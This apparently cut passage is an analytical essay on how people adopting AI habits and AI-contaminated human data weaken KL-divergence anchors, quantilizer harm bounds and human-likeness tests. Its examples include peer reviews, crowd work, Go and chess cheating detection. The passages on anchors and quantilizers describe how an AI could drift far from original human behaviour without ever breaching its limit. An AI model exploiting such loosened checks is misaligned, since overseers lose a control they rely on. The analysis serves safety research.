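By the end of 2025, about 89% of biomedical papers showed signs that a language model had helped write or edit them, according to Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*. They studied 1.2 million papers and 379 words that became suddenly more common after ChatGPT. Let *q* be the share of papers that now contain a given word, *p* the share that would contain it without AI, and *m* the share among AI-assisted papers. If a fraction β of papers had AI help, then

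$$q=(1-\beta)\,p+\beta\,m\quad\Rightarrow\quad \beta=\frac{q-p}{m-p}\;\ge\;\frac{q-p}{1-p}$$

The last step holds because *m* cannot exceed 1. The word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, while the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33%. So at least about 25% of abstracts (0.17/0.67) had AI help. Searching for abstracts that contain any word from a large set brings *m* close to 1, which makes the lower bound a good estimate of β.

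Older estimates were much lower. Several groups estimated 12% to 16% for 2024, largely because they reported only the excess, *q* − *p*. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated 31% of abstracts and 52% of full papers for the same year. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) estimates 54% for astronomy in 2025 and 87% by the first half of 2026.

These figures count any paper in which a model played some part, even if the model didn't write it. Most astronomers who declared AI use said it was for grammar, clarity or language editing. Use also varies within a paper. In passages of equal length, Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI in 68% of samples from discussion sections and 32% from methods sections. Use varies between countries too, from 28% of papers in the United Kingdom to 85% in South Korea across all of 2025.

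Drift in human writing is a source of error for this method. If researchers had started using "these" more often on their own, so that 36% of abstracts would contain it without AI, the lower bound would fall from 25% to 22%. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge this and expect drift to be smaller and slower than the effect of AI editing. The same kinds of words rose much more sharply in papers than in podcast speech, which supports their expectation. But a forecast based on 2018–2022 becomes less reliable the longer people live with AI text.

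Other written records have the same problem. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that words typical of AI became more common in news writing while comparable words did not, but journalists could have picked up the words themselves or pasted in AI text. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction, notes that once a word has entered speech, an author can use it without copying it from a model.

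Only a small part of the scientific vocabulary has changed. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) counts just over a thousand affected words among tens of millions of distinct ones. That share understates the change because some of the affected words are very common. "These", for example, appears in half of all biomedical abstracts.

Peer reviews matter more for this question than papers do, because a review should record an expert's own judgment. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned some willing reviewers at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, to a ban on language models and others to a rule that allowed the models for understanding papers and polishing text. A detection program, which can mistake polished human writing for AI writing, classified 48% of reviews under the ban as human-written and 35%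 under the looser rule.

In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, even though the survey excluded those the conference had caught. At another conference, ICLR 2026, the same detection program classified 43% of reviews as entirely human and 21% as entirely AI-generated, according to *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026). In 2024, Liang and colleagues estimated that models had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of review text at several conferences.

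The rule made almost no difference to the scores at ICML. On 940 papers that had reviewers from both groups, average scores differed by 0.002 points on a six-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.07. But the looser rule added AI text to only about 13% more of the reviews, so AI could have shifted the score in each of those reviews by half a point without the experiment detecting it.

### Crowd workers who answer with a chatbot

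AI developers and social scientists often pay people online to answer questions and treat the answers as human data. Xu and Malkin (2026) tested how many of these answers come from people in *A Penny for Your Prompts*. In July and August 2025, they ran a short survey about drones and privacy on two platforms and recorded what participants copied and pasted. They flagged anyone who both copied a question and pasted in a long passage from elsewhere, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI.

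They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each group had only about 50 people, and 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so a few operators may have run many of the accounts. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model to summarize text. Rates now differ so much between platforms that a single figure for "crowd workers" is of little use.

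The flagged answers also differed in content. When Xu and Malkin asked whom participants would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 flagged participants named a scientist, most often Alan Turing. Only one of the other 153 did. A researcher who pooled all 199 answers would conclude that 8.5% of people want to dine with a scientist, 13 times the share among the unflagged participants, even though nobody's taste had changed.

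Crowd workers' written answers are used to develop AI, and some of those answers are AI-generated. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk et al., 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 58 had used them to evaluate models' output and 38 to train models. Forty-four had noticed AI-generated answers, and six of those kept them in their data without any special treatment. Others may have received AI-generated answers without noticing.

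### Where each problem enters AI development

Human data enters a language model's development at three main points, and both contamination and drift can affect each of them.

| Use of human data | Contamination | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Text for the first stage of training | Papers, reviews and web pages contain AI text under human names | People's own writing and speech contain habits learned from AI |
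| Ratings of which response is better | A rater submits a chatbot's choice | A rater decides alone but has come to prefer chatbot style |
| Human baselines for tests | A "human" answer comes from a chatbot | The answer is the person's own, but earlier AI use shaped it |

The ratings are the hardest to check. Xu and Malkin could detect pasted text but could not tell whether workers also used a chatbot for multiple-choice questions, and choosing the better of two responses is a multiple-choice question. Ratings may also have produced some of the vocabulary that people are now picking up. Anderson and colleagues note that many researchers trace chatbots' overuse of certain words to training on human preferences. If people come to like those words because chatbots use them, raters will reward them again in the next round.

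Contamination and drift call for different responses. A developer can reduce contamination by paying for supervised work or discarding suspicious answers, and the remaining data still describes people. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin flagged nobody in a group they had asked not to use AI. Filtering can't remove drift, because the answers are the person's own.

A high human-likeness score also means something different in each case. If people have drifted toward a model, the score accurately reflects that the model resembles people today, but that resemblance is no longer independent evidence in the model's favor. The score is wrong if the baseline is contaminated, because it then compares one AI with another. An anchor trained on contaminated data could even learn to do things that no person would.

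### How language differs from Go

Professional Go players had a good reason to copy engines that beat them, but people who pick up a chatbot's vocabulary gain nothing comparable. Participants started using whichever word the chatbot had used, such as "mug" or "cup", in their own speech, mostly without noticing, even though neither word is better. The same could happen with moral arguments or political opinions, where a model has no proven advantage over the people who adopt its view.

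Go also has an agreed measure of quality, which is winning. A program can check whether computer code works, but there is no such test for a writing style or a view on euthanasia. The moral experiments measured how far people moved toward a chatbot, but the researchers could not have measured whether the change was for the better.

Language models also began by imitating people, unlike the self-taught Go engines that discovered human openings on their own. When a language model agrees with text from before 2022, it may only be repeating that text, including its errors, so the agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

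Yakura and colleagues conclude that human language "can no longer be treated as an independent external anchor". They are right that recent language is not fully independent of AI, since ChatGPT has measurably shaped some of it. But they measured the frequency of individual words, and people who say "meticulous" more often can still disagree with a chatbot on important questions.

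## What happens to an anchor when the people it copies have learned from AI?

If people have learned from an AI, an anchor retrained on their behavior restrains that AI less than the old anchor did, even if the AI itself hasn't changed. If people then follow the AI further each time the developer updates the anchor, the AI can end up far from where people started without ever exceeding its limit. Simple arithmetic shows how large these effects could be, but their actual size depends on what people copy, which AI they copy it from and whether the developer updates the anchor at all.

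### Mixing an AI's choices into human behavior

Suppose people choose among three actions. Let *H*₀ be their policy before they encounter the AI, *A* the AI's policy, and α the share of human choices that come to follow the AI. The new human policy is

$$H_1=(1-\alpha)\,H_0+\alpha A$$

This assumes that people copy everything the AI does, good or bad, at the same rate and otherwise behave as before. It also assumes that the anchor imitates people perfectly.

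Say people used to choose the three actions 70%, 28% and 2% of the time, while the AI chooses them 5%, 15% and 80% of the time. If α is 0.4, people now choose them 44%, 22.8% and 33.2% of the time. The AI's KL divergence from the old anchor is 2.73 nats, and its divergence from the new one is 0.53. A developer who allows at most 1 nat would have rejected this AI before and would accept it now.

An AI still in training also changes its behavior. Suppose the third action earns one point more than the others, and the developer uses a piKL-style penalty with λ = 0.5. The formula multiplies the third action's human probability by about 7.4 relative to the others. The trained AI chooses the third action 13% of the time with the old anchor and 79% of the time with the new one, although the reward and λ are the same.

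### How little copying it takes

The mixture formula puts a ceiling on how far the AI can be from the new anchor. Since a share α of human choices follows the AI, people choose each action *a* with probability at least α*A*(*a*). The ratio *A*(*a*)/*H*₁(*a*) is therefore never more than 1/α, and

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(A\,\|\,H_1)=\sum_a A(a)\ln\frac{A(a)}{H_1(a)}\;\le\;\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

The ceiling is 0.92 nats for α = 0.4, 2.3 nats for α = 0.1 and 4.6 nats for α = 0.01, whatever *H*₀ is. If people had never done what the AI does, the divergence from the old anchor would have been infinite, which amounts to a ban, but once people follow the AI in one choice out of a hundred, the divergence from the new anchor is at most 4.6 nats.

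For the corner pattern that took over professional Go, α was about 0.19 at its peak, which puts the ceiling at about 1.7 nats.

Cohen and colleagues use the same reasoning in their proof about imitators. The imitator assigns a small probability to people acting like a reward-seeking policy, and that probability limits how far the policy can diverge from the imitator. After drift, part of what people really do matches the AI's policy, so a better imitator can't solve the problem. Even their pessimistic imitator, which asks for help when it is unsure, only keeps an AI close to people as they now are.

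The total ceiling also depends on how the copying is spread among people. If everyone follows the AI in a random 40% of decisions, the ceiling of 0.92 nats applies to each decision and adds up to 92 nats over 100 decisions. If instead 40% of people always follow the AI, and the anchor takes account of earlier choices, as a language model does, the ceiling is 0.92 nats for the whole task, however long it lasts. This is because, after a few AI-like choices, the anchor predicts more of them, as if it had identified the person as one of the AI's followers.

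This makes a budget for a whole task easy to satisfy. With a budget of 10 nats, like the one in Cohen and colleagues' experiment, an AI could follow its own policy throughout if one person in 22,000 had completely adopted that policy.

Contamination has the same effect. A detection program estimated that 21% of the peer reviews for ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-generated. If that is right, an AI that writes reviews the way those were written is within about 1.6 nats of the supposedly human reviews, no matter how long each review is.

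### What happens to a quantilizer

A quantilizer's limit on harm weakens too. With *q* = 0.1, it does a harmful thing at most ten times as often as people do. If the human rate is 0.001, the quantilizer's rate is at most 0.01. If the human rate rises to 0.05, the limit rises to 0.5. The theorem still holds, but it now allows the quantilizer to do the harmful thing half the time.

If the AI always does the harmful thing, the human rate reaches 0.05 once people follow the AI in about one choice out of 20. More generally, if people originally cause harm at rate *h*₀ and the AI causes it at rate *h*ₐ, the limit becomes

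$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,h_0+\alpha\,h_a}{q}$$

Originally, the designer only needed to know how people behave. Now the limit depends on the AI's own rate of harm, which the designer usually doesn't know. Once α is at least *q*, the limit is at least as high as that rate. The AI's own policy would then satisfy the quantilizer's rule that no action may be more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is among people.

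People would probably notice a fiftyfold increase in a harm they recognize, such as car crashes. Harms that nobody has identified yet are more worrying, and a quantilizer was meant to limit those too.

### When the limit moves with people

So far people have moved once, toward an AI that stayed the same. Updating the anchor can also let the AI move, and people may then follow it again.

Suppose a single number describes how assertively drivers merge into traffic, and human drivers start at 0. The developer lets each new AI be at most δ more assertive than current human drivers, and the AI goes to that limit because merging faster earns more reward. Human drivers then close a fraction α of the gap, and the developer retrains the anchor on them. They move by αδ in each round, so after *n* rounds they have moved *n*αδ.

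With δ = 0.5 and α = 0.4, people move 0.2 per round. After ten rounds they are at 2.0, and the next AI can be at 2.5, five times the limit from where people started. A check against the updated anchor would never have found a violation, because the AI was never more than 0.5 from the drivers at the time.

The difference looks even bigger when measured by KL divergence. If people and the AI both vary around their averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the divergence is half the squared distance between the averages. The AI is 0.125 nats from current drivers and 3.125 nats from the original ones, which is 25 times as much.

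An updated anchor therefore limits how fast the AI can move, but not how far. The same is true of a reference that developers keep resetting to a recent copy of the model, but an anchor based on real people can look like an outside standard.

The movement stops if more assertive merging no longer earns more reward, or if people refuse to follow the AI. If people also return a share β of the way toward their old habits in each round, they settle at αδ/β. With β = 0.1, people settle at 2.0 and the AI at 2.5, but with β = 0.4, people settle at 0.5 and the AI at 1.0. Something like this happened with "delve", which podcast speakers took up after ChatGPT's release and later dropped.

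### Why retraining can look successful

Machine-learning researchers study a closely related problem called performative prediction, in which making a prediction changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, who discuss this example, call a model performatively stable if it is the best possible predictor of the behavior that results from using it, so retraining it on that behavior gives the same model back.

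One of their examples can be restated with a coin. Suppose the coin would land heads 60% of the time if nobody made a prediction, but each percentage point by which the prediction exceeds 50% adds 0.2 points to the true chance. The stable prediction is 62.5%, because 60 + 0.2 × 12.5 = 62.5. The forecaster is then right and has no reason to retrain. The new data don't show that the chance used to be 60%. An anchor that predicts today's people perfectly can hide drift in the same way.

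Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if people respond weakly enough to the model. The condition is ε < γ/β, where ε is how far people's behavior moves per unit of change in the model, γ is how sharply the prediction error curves, and β is how quickly the error's slope can change. This β is unrelated to people returning to old habits. Above that threshold, retraining may never converge.

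A stable point can also be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example where the model is a number θ, people respond by moving to *z* = εθ, and the loss is γθ²/2 − βθ*z*. Take γ = β = 1 and ε = 0.75. Each retraining picks the best θ for the current data, which multiplies θ by 0.75, so the model approaches zero. But once people's response is included, the loss is −θ²/4, and zero is the worst possible choice.

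Stability is even less reassuring for anchors. Miller and colleagues at least measure the loss that the designer cares about, whereas an anchor's training loss measures only how well it predicts people, not whether their behavior is harmful. An anchor could therefore be stable and optimal by Miller and colleagues' standards while people and the AI both did something dangerous.

In the original theory, behavior depends only on the model in use, so people would go back to normal if the AI disappeared. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets behavior also depend on people's previous behavior, which fits habits better. One of its examples applies the mixture formula again in every round.

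Another example shows how retraining can fail to settle. People's new position is 1 + ε*d* + εθ, where *d* is their old position and θ is the model. Since retraining sets θ equal to *d*, each step is 2ε times as large as the one before. The steps shrink if ε is below one half and grow if it is above. At exactly one half they stay the same size, as they do in the merging example.

If a new anchor predicts people's recent behavior well, that is weak evidence that the AI hasn't changed them. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove that a good fit is to be expected however people respond. Their theorem covers any "no-regret" learning method, meaning one whose average loss ends up close to or below that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. A random choice among all the models such a method has produced is approximately stable,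 meaning that it predicts the behavior it brings about nearly as well as any single model could. It becomes more stable the longer the method runs.

In the merging example, the wrong anchor is even the most accurate one. The updated anchor is one round behind, so it misses people's position by 0.2 each time. The best single anchor chosen in hindsight misses by about 0.57 over the ten rounds (as a root-mean-square average), and an anchor frozen at zero misses by about 1.24. A developer who chose among them by predictive accuracy would choose the updated anchor, which lets the AI keep moving.

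### Does fresh human data help?

Model collapse looks similar but has a different cause. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of small language models, the first on Wikipedia articles and each later one on text from the model before it. Later models got worse at predicting real articles. They produced more of the text that the first model was most likely to generate, but also some that it would never have generated. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, the models got only slightly worse.

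This happens even if people don't change. Rare behavior disappears because a finite sample often misses it, and the next model can't learn behavior that is missing from its data. Losing rare behavior makes an anchor's limit stricter, since the AI can no longer do unusual things that people occasionally do, whether brilliant or terrible. The newly invented behavior loosens the limit, because the anchor would give some probability to things that no person does.

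Later work disputes how serious the problem is. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) confirmed that models deteriorate when each generation's output replaces the earlier data, but found that they avoid collapse when new output is added to the original data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports that some researchers think this only delays collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, models can avoid collapse even as the share of real data shrinks toward zero. It also shows that without those assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily fast.

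Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. They found eight definitions in 28 papers, and two groups that disagreed about whether the same graph showed collapse. They consider the most catastrophic predictions unrealistic because developers don't delete all their old data after training a model, but they do expect models to lose some rare behavior.

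Their analysis of a simple case also shows how collapse differs from drift. When each model is a bell curve fitted to samples from the last one, the average wanders at random. After ten generations, it is typically about 0.3 standard deviations from the start with 100 samples per generation, and about 0.003 with a million. In the merging example, people moved 2.0 in the same number of rounds, and more data wouldn't have reduced that, because the AI pulled them in the same direction every time.

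The usual remedies for model collapse assume that AI hasn't changed the people who produce fresh human data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites research showing that models remain stable if a high enough proportion of their training data is real. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) models an AI's divergence from "typical human behavior" and treats that behavior as fixed. Fresh human data is a good remedy for AI-generated text in the training set, but it doesn't correct for people coming to behave more like AI.

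Old human data helps. If a fixed share φ of the anchor always comes from people's original behavior, the AI in the merging example stops at δ/φ. It stops at 1.0, twice the limit δ, when half the anchor is old data, and at 2.5 when one-fifth is.

Simply adding each round's data to the existing data is less effective, because the original data's share keeps shrinking. The AI would reach 1.1 after ten rounds instead of 2.5, and about 2.1 after a hundred. It would keep moving forever, though more and more slowly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result therefore doesn't apply to drift, and a developer who wants a firm limit has to give the original data a fixed weight.

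### Is the loop already running?

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, looked for signs of a loop between language models and their users. Their mathematical model has one AI and *N* − 1 people, all estimating the same quantity. The AI learns from the people's opinions, and the people learn from the AI. Each person treats the AI as an independent source, although its opinion is partly based on their own, so they count the same evidence twice.

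Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's stated opinion and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. If (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, everyone eventually finds the truth. If it is above 1, the probability that they do is zero, and they become confident in a false answer. With 100 people, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough to cross this threshold. Qiu and colleagues point out that people may trust an opinion less when it comes from a larger group, so a chatbot with millions of users doesn't automatically cross it.

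The researchers looked for real-world evidence in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with GPT models over a year. If newer versions had learned from people already influenced by older ones, the range of ideas in users' messages might start to shrink faster whenever a new version arrived. For ideas about morality, politics and religion, the trend turned downward at all three version changes they could test.

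Other results were mixed. Over the whole year, the diversity of these ideas fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users, using six measures of diversity. All six estimates suggested a decline after version changes, but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence early-stage and say they don't know why diversity dropped.

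Even a clear drop would show only that users' messages became more alike, not that they became more like the model's. The drop might also have come from people using a new version for different tasks. An updated anchor that moves with its AI round after round is therefore still a theoretical possibility. People have moved toward an AI at least once, in Go openings, but nobody has yet shown the full cycle, in which a developer retrains an anchor on those people and they then move further toward the AI.

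### How much depends on the assumptions

The three-action example can show which assumptions matter. The table gives the AI's divergence from an anchor that copies people perfectly.

| What people do after meeting an AI | AI's divergence from the anchor |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 2.73 nats |
| 40% of choices follow the AI | 0.53 nats |
| 40% follow the AI and 20% go to a new action that the AI never takes | 0.60 nats |
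| 40% follow a different but similar AI | 0.62 nats |
| 40% follow an AI that behaves much more like people | 2.34 nats |

New human ideas, such as Go players' novel moves that differ from the engine's first choice, hardly strengthen the anchor. They make human play more varied, but they don't make the AI's moves any rarer. As long as 40% of human choices still follow the AI, the ceiling of 0.92 nats applies whatever people do with the other 60%.

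It matters much more which AI people learned from. In the table, the similar AI chooses the three actions 10%, 20% and 70% of the time, and learning from it weakens the anchor almost as much as learning from the AI under test. The more human-like one chooses them 60%, 35% and 5% of the time and does little damage. In general, if people learned from an AI with policy *B*,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(A\,\|\,H_1)\;\le\;\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(A\,\|\,B)$$

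so the less *A* and *B* have in common, the more room there is for the anchor to tell them apart. In Go, switching engines probably wouldn't help much, since Leela Zero and KataGo seem to have similar standards. Language models that learned from each other's output may be similar too.

An anchor weakens only where people have copied the AI. Go players improved mostly in the opening. Suppose a game consists of 100 decisions like the one in the example, and people follow the AI in 40% of their choices, but only during the first 20 decisions. The AI's total divergence falls from 273 nats to 229, so the anchor keeps most of its force over the whole game. But it loses about four-fifths of its force in the opening, which an average over the game would not show.

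People can also adopt an AI's good ideas and reject its harmful ones. If they do, harmful actions remain rare in human behavior, and the anchor still discourages them. The remaining problem is harm that people fail to recognize. How much this helps depends on whether people examine what they copy, which the tests for memorization in Go couldn't determine even for opening moves.

Freezing the anchor stops it from moving as people copy the AI. In the three-action example, the AI's divergence stays at 2.73 nats however much people copy it. In the merging example, neither the AI nor the people who follow it can go past 0.5. Bakhtin and colleagues used a frozen anchor for their Diplomacy program.

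The protection depends on when the developer froze the anchor. If people had already copied the AI in 40% of their choices by then, the divergence would stay at 0.53 nats. A frozen anchor also discourages improvements that people have since adopted for good reasons, including most of the new Go openings. Its data doesn't cover situations that arose later, and Cohen and colleagues expect a reward-seeking AI to be least constrained in those situations.

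## Can human-likeness scores still tell people from machines?

Human-likeness scores can still separate people from machines, but the result depends on which people are used for comparison. If people come to play or write more like AI, comparison with old human records makes honest people look like machines, but updating the records makes machines look more like people.

The best evidence comes from chess, where researchers have spent years building models that predict human moves, and tournament organizers need to tell honest play from engine-assisted play.

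### Counting matched moves

The simplest score is the share of human moves that a model predicts. In *Introducing Maia* (2020), the Maia Chess team tested its models on nine groups of online players rated from 1100 to 1999, with about 500,000 positions per group. The team left out the first ten half-moves of each game, which many players know by heart, and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

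In 2020, the move-matching score clearly separated models of people from chess engines. Versions of Stockfish weakened to play at a human level matched 35% to 40% of human players' moves, while the Maia models matched between 46% and just over 52%. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) reports that even Maia's lowest score equaled the best result from any version of the engines Stockfish and Leela. When a player made a terrible blunder, Maia predicted that exact blunder about a quarter of the time.

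The latest model in this line is Maia-3, trained on online blitz games (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026, *Chessformer*). It uses the current position, the seven before it and both players' ratings to assign a probability to every legal move. The move it rated most likely matched the human move 57.1% of the time, compared with 55.9% for Allie, the previous leader, and 51.6% for the original Maia models on the same positions.

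Those positions came from games played in 2022, before any of the games that Maia-3 learned from. Other researchers have tested their models on people from other years:

| Model | Games it learned from | Games in the test | Moves matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | January 2023 to July 2025 | 2022 | 57.1% |
| Maia-3 | January 2023 to July 2025 | May 2026 | 57.5% |
| A rival that also sees the clock | 2023 to December 2025 | May 2026 | 57.9% |
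| Otter | 2024 | 2024 | 55.2% |

The two May 2026 results come from *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026). Dziwniel and Lu built the rival model and followed Maia-3's rules for choosing positions. Kumar S (2026) used slower games in *Otter*, so Otter's figure doesn't show that it is worse than the others.

Maia-3 predicted the moves of players from 2026 about as well as those of players from 2022, which suggests that ordinary online players did not change much in those four years. This isn't proof, because the two tests may have included different mixes of players, or people may have changed in a way that made them easier to predict. Suppose players choose move A 60% of the time and move B 40% of the time. Even a perfect model can match only 60% of their moves, by always predicting A. If most of them then learn from an engine that A is better,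 and they choose it 90% of the time, the same prediction matches 90% of their moves, although the model hasn't improved.

None of these tests compares AI with people whom engines never influenced. According to the Maia team, engines had clearly surpassed every human by 2005, so almost everyone in the data learned or practiced chess when superhuman advice was available.

Match rates are least useful for telling engines from the strongest players. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and chess master, designed the main statistical test for cheating. He gives the expected rates in *Prof. Regan's statistical system* (Regan, 2025). Players rated 1400 choose Stockfish's preferred move about 39% of the time, players rated 2100 about 50%, and players rated 2800 about 61%. Stockfish wasn't designed to imitate people, but it gets a higher human-likeness score on elite players than Maia-3 gets on online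 players. The two scores come from different kinds of games, so they don't rank the programs.

### Scoring the probabilities

A match rate counts only a model's first choice and ignores how likely the model thought the other moves were. *Maia-2* (2024) therefore also reports perplexity, which uses the probability τ that the model gave to each move people actually played:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln \tau(a_i)\Big)$$

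Here *N* is the number of moves. A perplexity of 4 means the model's uncertainty was about the same as in a choice among four equally likely moves, so lower is better. For the players who choose A 60% of the time and B 40%, a model that predicts exactly those shares and one that gives A 99% and B 1% both match 60% of the moves, but the first has a perplexity of about 2.0 and the second about 6.3.

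Perplexity barely changes when a model gives a little probability to things people would never do, which is the same weakness Cohen and colleagues found in the training of imitators. Like the match rate, it also depends on whose moves are in the test.

Dziwniel and Lu found a difference between people and models that barely shows in an average score. They trained two versions of a smaller model, only one of which could see the players' clocks. Over all positions, the two versions matched 56.2% and 55.5% of human moves. But when players had less than 5% of their starting time left, they blundered on 11.6% of moves. On the same boards, the version that saw the clock blundered on 11.4%, and the other on 9.5%.

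The second version played too well to be human when short of time, which is when people play worst. Most published models would probably have the same fault, because their makers remove rushed moves from the training data or don't show the model the clock. The usual tests also leave out rushed moves, so they can't reveal this fault.

### A Go professional who used an engine

Cheating detection is a practical test of these scores because a wrong answer can end an honest player's career. In September 2020, a 13-year-old Go professional used an engine in an online tournament game against a leading player, and confessed in November. Shin and colleagues compared her first 50 moves in that game with her opening moves in the 51 other games of her professional career.

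In the game with engine help, her moves fell short of the engine's best choice by an average of 1.02 percentage points of winning chances, compared with 2.35 in her other games. The medians were much closer, at 0.60 and 0.75, so her typical move had hardly improved. Most of the difference in averages came from fewer large mistakes, which fits the much smaller spread of her results in that game.

This comparison has an advantage over one with other professionals because, if every professional had learned from engines, her own games would already reflect most of that change. But a 13-year-old improves quickly, and a sudden honest improvement would also have looked suspicious.

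Detection looks easier here than it is because the researchers already knew which game to examine. Given how much her moves varied in the honest games, a normal approximation suggests that a 50-move average would be as low as 1.02 by luck about 1.4% of the time. Among 51 honest games, one might therefore expect about 0.7 to average that low. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because a few large mistakes skew the distribution. Still, someone who searched her record without knowing about the confession could easily have found an innocent game that looked just as suspicious.

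### Regan's test for chess

Regan's method estimates how often an honest player of a given strength should choose the engine's move, then measures how far the player exceeded that. He sets out the model in *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds* (Regan, 2025). Let *p*₁ be the probability that the player finds the best move, and δᵢ the amount by which the engine rates move *i* below it. In simplified form,

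$$p_i=p_1^{\,\exp(\beta\delta_i)}$$

where β is larger for stronger players. The probabilities must add up to 1, which determines *p*₁. Suppose a position has one best move and two equally inferior ones. If exp(βδ) is 2 for the inferior moves, the probabilities are 50%, 25% and 25%. For a stronger player, it might be 3, and the probabilities would be about 59%, 20.5% and 20.5%. The full model replaces β with separate measures of a player's strategic judgment, consistency and depth of thought.

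Adding up the probabilities of the engine's first choice over all turns gives the expected number of matches. If *M* is the actual number and *pₜ* the probability on turn *t*, the basic test is

$$z=\frac{M-\sum_t p_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t p_t(1-p_t)}}$$

so *z* measures the surplus in standard deviations. Regan then corrects for the fact that a player's successive decisions are not independent. He runs similar tests on the size of players' mistakes, and on matches that also count moves the engine rates equally good.

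The international chess federation, FIDE, checks for cheating in two stages. A quick screening compares each player with the average for the same rating. The full test takes hours per game and considers how hard the positions were. Regan reports that the full test most often clears the player, because the best moves in their positions were unusually obvious.

How strongly a high *z* suggests cheating depends on how common cheating is. A value of 3.54 occurs by chance about once in 5,000 honest performances, and Regan estimates that between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10,000 players cheat at in-person chess. Among 10,000 such players, about two honest ones would score that high, along with one or two cheats if the test caught every one. Online, where perhaps 1 player in 50 cheats, the same threshold would flag up to 200 cheats for every two honest players. Regan treats a *z* of 2.5 as the minimum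 for supporting other evidence and 5 as the level where statistics alone might justify a verdict.

A player who cheats on only a few moves is much harder to catch, because a match rate over the whole game can miss the cheating. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) shows with simulated games that even a very small amount of engine help can change results a great deal.

### When honest players improve

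Regan trained his model on in-person games from 2010 through 2019. In the interview *Will it become fair enough?* (Krunic, 2024), he says that in 2011, when he had little data on weaker players, he had found an almost straight-line relationship between rating and engine agreement. As the data grew to cover the full range of ratings, the line no longer fit, and he switched to curves at the end of 2019.

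Then the pandemic froze official ratings while young players kept improving. Regan left the model unchanged and corrected the players' ratings with an estimated growth curve. In *should these quantities be linear* (2023), he gives the example of Velpula Sarayu, a young Indian player officially rated 1845, whose true strength he estimated at 2398.

By Regan's expected match rates, a player rated 1845 should agree with Stockfish about 46% of the time, and one rated 2398 about 55%. Over 400 moves, roughly a nine-game tournament, an honest player of 2398 strength would match about 3.5 standard deviations more often than expected at 1845. A true 1845 player should do that by luck only about once in 4,000 tournaments, so the outdated rating would have made ordinary play look like strong evidence of cheating.

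Regan reports that his correction stayed accurate across whole tournaments, but he designed it for growing children. A gain that all players share is harder to notice because it doesn't change their ratings. One reading of Ben-Moshe and Genesove's data on draws is that players rated 2000 now play as players rated 2144 did before the pandemic. If so, they should match the engine about 2.3 percentage points more often than the old model predicts. Over 400 moves, the share of honest players above a *z* of 2.5 would rise from 0.6% to about 5.5%.

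Engine-assisted preparation could have a similar effect. Regan told the Los Angeles Times in *A top expert on chess cheating explains how AI has transformed human play* (2022) that games now routinely follow known moves for 15 turns, while his screening normally starts at turn 9. An honest player who plays seven engine moves memorized at home and matches the engine on half of the other 38 matches it on about 58% of moves overall. The old model allows for players' preparation in the 2010s, but not for any increase since then.

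A tester can respond by raising the threshold, but this lets more cheats through. Suppose a test flags any 50-move game in which a player matches the engine on at least 60% of moves, and a cheat consults the engine on one move in three. The table uses the normal approximation.

| Honest match rate | Threshold | Honest games flagged | Cheats' games flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 0.2% | 50% |
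| 50% | 60% | 8% | 84% |
| 50% | 70% | 0.2% | 31% |

When honest players improve from 40% to 50%, false alarms become about 40 times as common. Raising the threshold to 70% brings false alarms back down, but the test then catches 31% of cheaters' games instead of 50%. Longer records help because luck averages out, but the cheater's advantage over honest players is still smaller than before.

Regan is now retraining the model on games from January 2025 onward. This should protect honest players who have learned from engines, because the model will expect them to match engines more often. It will also make a given amount of engine-like play less suspicious. If 2% of the players in an online training set were undetected cheats, the model would learn some of their engine moves as human ones. Regan limits this problem by using in-person games, where few players are likely to be cheating.

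### Judges and detectors of AI text

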